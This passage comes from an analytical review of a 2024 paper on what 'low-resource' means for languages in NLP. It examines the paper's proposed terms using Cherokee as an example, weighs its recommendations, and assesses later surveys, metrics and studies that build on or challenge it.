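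The grades for native speakers come from UNESCO's experts, who graded languages by which generations speak them and, separately, by what share of the community does. Nigatu and colleagues instead describe the grades as a scale for the number of speakers, but the experts thought it impossible to set a firm rule for absolute numbers. A language with 500 speakers can therefore rate as safe for transmission if everyone, including children, speaks it, although the experts consider any small community vulnerable. They also warn against relying on one factor alone or adding the grades together.

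Several of the other terms have no cutoff. Nigatu and colleagues don't say how few linguists make a language expert-constrained, or how little web text makes it low-web resource. Researchers could still disagree about where the boundary is, as they do with "low-resource", but they would all be talking about the same shortage.

Agency has no term, although Nigatu and colleagues say it runs through the other three aspects. It would be hard to label a language by agency, since one project may consult speakers at every stage while another downloads their text without asking. Stating who requested a tool and who controls the data would probably be more useful than assigning a grade.

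### Describing Cherokee in full

Cherokee is low-affluence, because each of its 2,000 speakers would have to earn $50 million a year to reach Hammarström's cutoff. It is politically disadvantaged in federal communication, though the Cherokee Nation is itself a government and has its own Cherokee translation office. Its native orthography is a syllabary of 85 characters that each stand for a syllable. Its data puts it in Class 1, and its technology is Vital.

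The grade for speakers is harder to assign. According to Wikipedia, UNESCO rates Cherokee as definitely endangered in Oklahoma and severely endangered in North Carolina, so the language needs two labels. The same article cites a 2019 report that only five people under 50 were fluent, which sounds closer to "severely endangered" everywhere. If under 1% of the Cherokee Nation speaks the language, UNESCO's separate scale for share of speakers would make it critically endangered. Someone would still have to assess documentation, experts and online presence.

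Even incomplete, this description is far more useful than "low-resource". A developer can see that Cherokee already has a writing system and a good range of tools, and that it most lacks young speakers. But the description requires nine judgements, several of them debatable, and some will go out of date sooner than others. Describing every language in a 101-language translation benchmark, like the one in the survey, would require 909 judgements.

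Nigatu and colleagues concede that a language may lack several things at once and that separate terms are difficult to use in multilingual work. They argue that researchers should still provide careful documentation and, at a minimum, state plainly in each paper what they mean by "low-resource". One sentence could be enough, such as "We call a language low-resource if it has fewer than 10,000 labelled examples." This minimum is easier to defend than the full vocabulary because it takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to settle what "politically-disadvantaged" means.

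It is also more consistent with Nigatu's remark to MBZUAI that "communities should get to define how their languages are viewed". Researchers can state their criteria without first giving a community's language nine grades, some of which its speakers might reject.

### Recommendations

The survey most directly supports asking researchers to state their criterion for calling a language "low-resource". Some papers never stated one, and the term covered shortages of things as different as labelled data and native speakers. Nigatu and colleagues also ask researchers to explain how a language's characteristics limit their results, and the survey gives reasons for this, such as the long words of Inuktitut.

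Nigatu and colleagues' third request to researchers is to engage with speakers. Their survey offers less support for this request. The Kanien'kéha project shows that consultation can change what researchers build and which recordings they use, but Nigatu and colleagues didn't compare tools from projects that consulted speakers with tools from those that didn't.

The recommendations to everyone else rest mainly on the authors' wider views and on other literature. The authors encourage communities to form grassroots organisations like Masakhane, where researchers who speak different languages build technology together, and to include native speakers from outside NLP. They want the main conferences to offer alternative paper tracks, reduce costs for researchers from these communities and meet in more varied places. They say universities should support work across disciplines and work with local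 organisations to document marginalised languages, and companies should subsidise resources for communities and make their products accessible to them.

These may all be good ideas, but the survey covered how papers define and study languages. It has no data on who can't afford a conference, whether a different venue would help them attend, or what effect a company's subsidy has.

Nigatu and colleagues recommend that governments provide supportive policies, funding and digital inclusion. Kenya's profile lends this some support, since the country's constitutional promise achieved little without money. Nigatu and colleagues also ask funding agencies to favour underrepresented researchers and to require technology that is relevant to the community it serves. A funder could start by asking applicants what the language lacks and which of its speakers want the proposed tool.

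## How later work has used and challenged the paper

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP in Miami in November 2024. Nigatu told MBZUAI that nothing innate makes a language low-resource, and that engineers exclude languages by how they design their systems. The paper is less clear-cut. It lists features such as the long words of Inuktitut among the difficulties, though engineers can design around these. Choudhury described an important debate in the field about how technology serves some languages and not others.

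Tonja and Rosman were also affiliated with Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds language technology. In the company post *Celebrating Excellence*, Shikwambane (2024) quotes Tonja as saying that progress for these languages "isn't just about creating more data". Shikwambane adds that the company's translation and speech service, Vulavula, and its language model, InkubaLM, fit the paper's approach. Shikwambane doesn't say who asked for these products or how speakers use them, both of which a developer should explain under that approach.

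### Surveys of African and South Asian languages

In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 734 papers from 2019 to 2024. They cite Nigatu and colleagues' argument that "low-resource" involves people and politics as well as data, and conclude that African languages may face different conditions from low-resource languages elsewhere. They therefore limit their survey to Africa, whose countries share much of their history, economic difficulties and research policy.

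Continent is still a rough guide to a language's circumstances, since Africa has both isiZulu and the endangered Numma-guhooni. The 734 papers in the survey cover 2,271 African languages and dialects, but more than 70% of these appear in fewer than five papers. The 20 most studied include Tsonga, with 2.5 million speakers, and several other South African languages that rank much lower by number of speakers than by number of papers.

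Alabi and colleagues classify papers mainly by language, task and technique, and by whether the researchers released a dataset or model, so most of their results concern artifacts rather than people or funding. However, they report that publications rose from about 47 in 2019 to more than 207 in 2023, and they suspect that community groups such as Masakhane and dedicated funding programmes helped. Nigatu and colleagues had recommended both kinds of support. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the general growth of NLP could also explain the rise, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

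Poria and Huang (2025) use less of the paper in *Bhaasha, Bhāṣā, Zaban*, their survey of South Asian languages. They cite it, together with the study of Gondi by Mehta and colleagues, for the statement that definitions of "low-resource" vary with "data availability and digital presence". The statement omits politics and agency, although Nigatu and colleagues had cited the Gondi study for its politics. Poria and Huang then call a language low-resource if it lacks data and standard benchmarks for most NLP tasks.

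They state a criterion, which is the minimum Nigatu and colleagues asked for, but it is harder to see how they apply it. They give Hindi as an example of a widely spoken language that is still under-resourced, but they also report that it has datasets for all the major tasks. They present their definition as an advance on ones based solely on the number of speakers, but such definitions were rare in Nigatu and colleagues' sample.

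### Counting datasets per speaker

Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, cite the paper's four aspects to show how broad "low-resource" is, and then measure one part of it. Their Resource Density Index (RDI) is the number of catalogued datasets for every million speakers:

RDI = datasets / (speakers / 1,000,000)

They calculated it for the world's 200 most widely spoken languages from two catalogues and averaged the results. One was the LRE Map, to which researchers mostly submit their own datasets, and the other was that of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes datasets under licence. Indonesian has 252.4 million speakers, 31 datasets in the first catalogue and 3 in the second, so its index is

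(31 / 252.4 + 3 / 252.4) / 2 ≈ (0.12 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 0.07.

For 118 of the 200 languages, the index is zero because neither catalogue lists anything for them. Another 23 have an index below 0.1, which means fewer than one dataset per ten million speakers. Only 21 have an index above 1.

Tan and Duan next checked whether these 141 languages really lacked datasets. For each language, they searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and took up to 400 papers that mentioned the language along with a word such as "corpus". They then used a language model to pick out 812 apparent datasets from the passages where those papers cited other work. Human annotators rejected 145 because they were something else, such as a dictionary, or could not be confirmed. Merging duplicates left 609 datasets in 53 languages.

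| Language | Speakers (millions) | Datasets in the two catalogues | Catalogue index | Datasets in research papers | Index from papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 252.4 | 34 | 0.07 | 196 | 0.78 |
| Swahili | 87.2 | 4 | 0.02 | 19 | 0.22 |
| Assamese | 23.6 | 1 | 0.02 | 31 | 1.31 |
| Xhosa | 19.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Setswana | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 1.90 |
| Central Kurdish | 6.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 17 | 2.79 |

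The catalogues miss many datasets, but the ones the search found are very unevenly spread across languages. Almost a third are Indonesian. Of the 118 languages with nothing in either catalogue, the search found datasets for 35, and for more than half of those it found only one or two. It found none for the other 83. Some of these gaps may come from the search itself, which covered mostly papers in English. Tan and Duan noticed that several important Indonesian datasets first appeared in papers written in Indonesian. Tan and Duan also left out Hugging Face, a popular site where anyone can upload a dataset, so a language missing from the catalogues may be easy to find there.

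Tan and Duan found 609 datasets in papers, but 253 of them were not openly available. These had dead links or no links, or could be obtained only through restricted channels such as a paid licence.

The index is a poor guide to what an engineer can build. Central Kurdish scores more than three times as high as Indonesian on datasets from papers, although Indonesian has over eleven times as many of them. A program learns from the data it gets, however many people speak the language. Like the Joshi classes, the index counts a tiny dataset the same as a huge one. Tan and Duan say they divide by the number of speakers only to make languages of different sizes comparable. They cite Nigatu and colleagues in support, but that paper offers little, because its survey includes languages such as Quechua that researchers call low-resource despite their millions of speakers.

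Tan and Duan's more important result raises a problem for Nigatu and colleagues' suggestion to describe a language's data by its Joshi class. The Joshi classes also rely on the catalogues of the LDC and of the European association under which the LRE Map was developed. If those catalogues miss most of a language's datasets, its class may be too low. The right response may then be to list and preserve existing datasets, which costs much less than collecting new ones.

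### Qualitative criteria and knowledge graphs

*In Data or Invisible* (Mbengue, 2026) proposes a doctoral project to improve how knowledge graphs cover different languages. Knowledge graphs, such as Wikidata, are databases of things and the relations between them. Mbengue describes the criteria of Nigatu and colleagues as qualitative and says that only Joshi and colleagues offer a quantitative approach.

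The description is fair to the survey itself, but it overlooks the terms Nigatu et al. recommend, some of which are based on numbers, such as Hammarström's "low-affluence" and the levels of digital support. Mbengue's summary of the four aspects also omits agency, which is the hardest to count.

In *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?*, Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues (2026) counted each language's Wikipedia articles and the entities labelled in that language in three knowledge graphs, then grouped the languages into six classes modelled on Joshi's. They compared the new classes with Joshi's using a score that is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The three graphs scored between 0.56 and 0.63, largely because all the groupings put the same large set of languages at the bottom. Above that level, a language's position for one kind of data was a weak guide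 to its position for another. This is good evidence for the 2024 paper's point that a lack of "data" can mean different things.

The remedy also depends on whether a language is short of entities or articles. If it has many articles but few entities, a program can extract facts from the text. If it has more entities than articles, a program can generate text from the facts. Nigatu and colleagues wanted precise descriptions to lead to this kind of targeted help.

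Mbengue and colleagues' final definition is less helpful. A language is low-resource if it is in the bottom quarter for both articles and entities, medium-resource if it is in the middle half for both, and high-resource if it is in the top quarter for both. A language that is low on one count and in the middle on the other has no category, and one that is absent from Wikipedia or the graphs is "missing" instead of low-resource.

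These boundaries also move with the data. If every Wikipedia doubled in size, the boundaries would double too and no language would change category. A language can only leave the bottom quarter by overtaking others. These categories are useful for choosing which languages to work on first, but when they are used to measure progress, their definition makes the goal move, as in Zeno's paradox.

### Shares of a model's training data

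In *Low-resource language*, Valentinelli (2026) argues that older classifications miss a new form of inequality. They "rely heavily on sociopolitical vitality, artifacts, and human resources", but a language can be strong in all three and still make up a tiny part of a large language model's training data. The abstract doesn't name Nigatu and colleagues, but its list closely resembles three of their aspects.

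Valentinelli keeps four existing criteria and adds a fifth, under which a language is high-resource only if it has a dominant or co-dominant share of a given model's training data. Italian and German fail this test for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 but have strong institutions, so Valentinelli calls them "few-resource" and reserves "low-resource" for languages that have neither such a share of the data nor strong institutions.

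The 2024 paper already partly answers Valentinelli, since it counts exclusion from pretrained models as a lack of technology. But this covers only whether a model includes a language at all, so Valentinelli adds something by considering how much of the language it includes.

A language's share of the training data is an odd measure of its resources, though, because it ignores the size of the training set. If German makes up 1% of a 10-trillion-word set, it has 100 billion words. A language that makes up half of a 100-billion-word set has only 50 billion, yet it would count as high-resource and German as few-resource. The same language can also get different labels in different models. And as Valentinelli acknowledges, companies increasingly keep their training data secret, so outsiders often can't calculate a language's share.

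The two terms are also easy to confuse. In *Tracing English interference in AI-generated German*, Valentinelli (2026) writes that developers effectively treat Spanish, French and Chinese as "low-resource". Under the new scheme, these would presumably be few-resource languages because they have strong institutions.

### Do communities benefit?

Nigatu and colleagues advise researchers to work with speakers. *Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) doesn't cite their paper but provides independent evidence on what researchers promise those speakers. It examines 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource NLP, mainly their introductions, and records each paper's goal, how its writers planned to reach it and what evidence they gave.

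Serving a particular community was a stated goal in 55% of the papers, and reducing inequality in 48%. Ousidhoum and colleagues judged that 42% relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, warnings of a threat, self-citations, or broad promises with little connection to what they had built. Support came from earlier NLP papers in 76 cases, and from scientific work in other fields or opinion polls in only nine.

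Their appendix also reports that 85% of the papers set out an explicit path from the technical work to a benefit. The two results are consistent because a paper can, for example, state that a translation tool will help a community get medical information without any sign that people there would use it.

Ousidhoum and colleagues found that 11% of the papers they examined made unsupported claims about saving languages or decolonisation. This figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because they started from well-known papers and searched for words such as "revival" and "decolonization". They also compared ten papers on multilingual or low-resource work with ten on English or Chinese that tackled the same tasks. The first group more often promised social benefits such as disaster relief or lower ethnic tension. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the comparison is fair because the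 technical work was similar. They add that reviewers may pressure researchers to justify working on a language other than English.

Their evidence on participation is weaker. They looked at papers with more than 15 authors, a common format for projects that recruit many speakers, and found that these papers supplied about 2% of new authors since 2015 but made up "only 0.005%" of publications. The yearly counts in their appendix show 431 such papers out of 79,650, which is about 0.5%, or about a hundred times the quoted figure. Since each of these papers has at least 16 authors, it is unsurprising that they supplied 2% of new authors.

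They also report that first-time authors of these papers almost never publish again. This would seriously weaken the case for recommending large community projects as a way into research, but they give no comparable figure for newcomers on smaller papers, and people who first published in 2025 have had little time to publish again.

Their argument about representation holds without these numbers. A researcher who belongs to a community doesn't automatically know what all its speakers want, because age, income, schooling and access to technology divide people who share a language. So when a project follows the advice to "engage with community members", it matters which members it consults. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest asking who the intended users are, how the researchers learned what those users need, and whether anyone would make the same claim about a language like English. A reviewer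 can check the answers to these questions more easily than whether a project has followed a general call for engagement.

### What researchers call low-resource now

Of the five works above that cite Nigatu and colleagues, only the African survey applies the wider definition, using it to choose which languages to cover. The other four acknowledge that "low-resource" is a broad term but define or measure it by some kind of data. This isn't necessarily a failure, since Nigatu and colleagues did not rule out data as a criterion. Tan and Duan say explicitly that datasets are only one part of the matter.

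Other papers from 2025 and 2026 still use "low-resource" in different ways, whether or not their writers knew the survey. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, notes that there is no consensus on the term, then gives a general definition based on a shortage of parallel data (texts paired with their translations). That definition suits machine translation, but it could also include a language with a large literature that nobody had translated. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) points out that the term can also refer to a task or subject area in a well-supplied language, an ambiguity that Nigatu and colleagues had to remove from their own sample.

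Some papers add categories below "low-resource". *BYOL* (2026), which describes a way to add languages to large language models, sorts languages by their digital footprint and includes an "extreme-low-resource" category. *Oral to Web* (2026) is about "zero resource" languages of Bangladesh and contributes 107 hours of transcribed recordings in 40 languages. That averages under three hours per language, but it means the recorded languages no longer have zero resources.

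*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) counts Czech, Hungarian and Serbian as low-resource alongside Swahili and Telugu. The languages were chosen partly because the Qwen3 models had relatively little training in them. But Joshi and colleagues had put Hungarian in Class 4, one class below English. An American programme for low-resource languages had also included Hungarian some twenty years earlier, so the label has been applied to it through several generations of technology.

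Of the later papers, *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) uses the term "low-resource" most carefully. It tests its method partly on well-supplied languages with most of their data removed, and calls these experiments "data-constrained" instead. It gives three reasons. The languages still have large bilingual dictionaries. Their remaining text is a sample of the web and covers many topics, whereas the text in a truly low-resource language may be mostly scripture, government documents or Wikipedia. And many low-resource languages have no standard benchmark for testing the result. Nigatu and colleagues had found papers that called such simulations low-resource.

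New workshops also continue to use the label "low-resource" in their names. A workshop held in Bulgaria in September 2025 published the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Advancing NLP for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), and another series published the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Organisers have reason to prefer a broad, widely recognised name, and Nigatu and colleagues used the term in their own title.

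A Change.org petition, *stop calling languages low resource*, calls for an end to the label, which the 2024 paper doesn't do. According to the petition, the label attributes a deficit to a language and its speakers when the causes are historical exclusion, lack of investment and biased technology. Nigatu told MBZUAI something similar.
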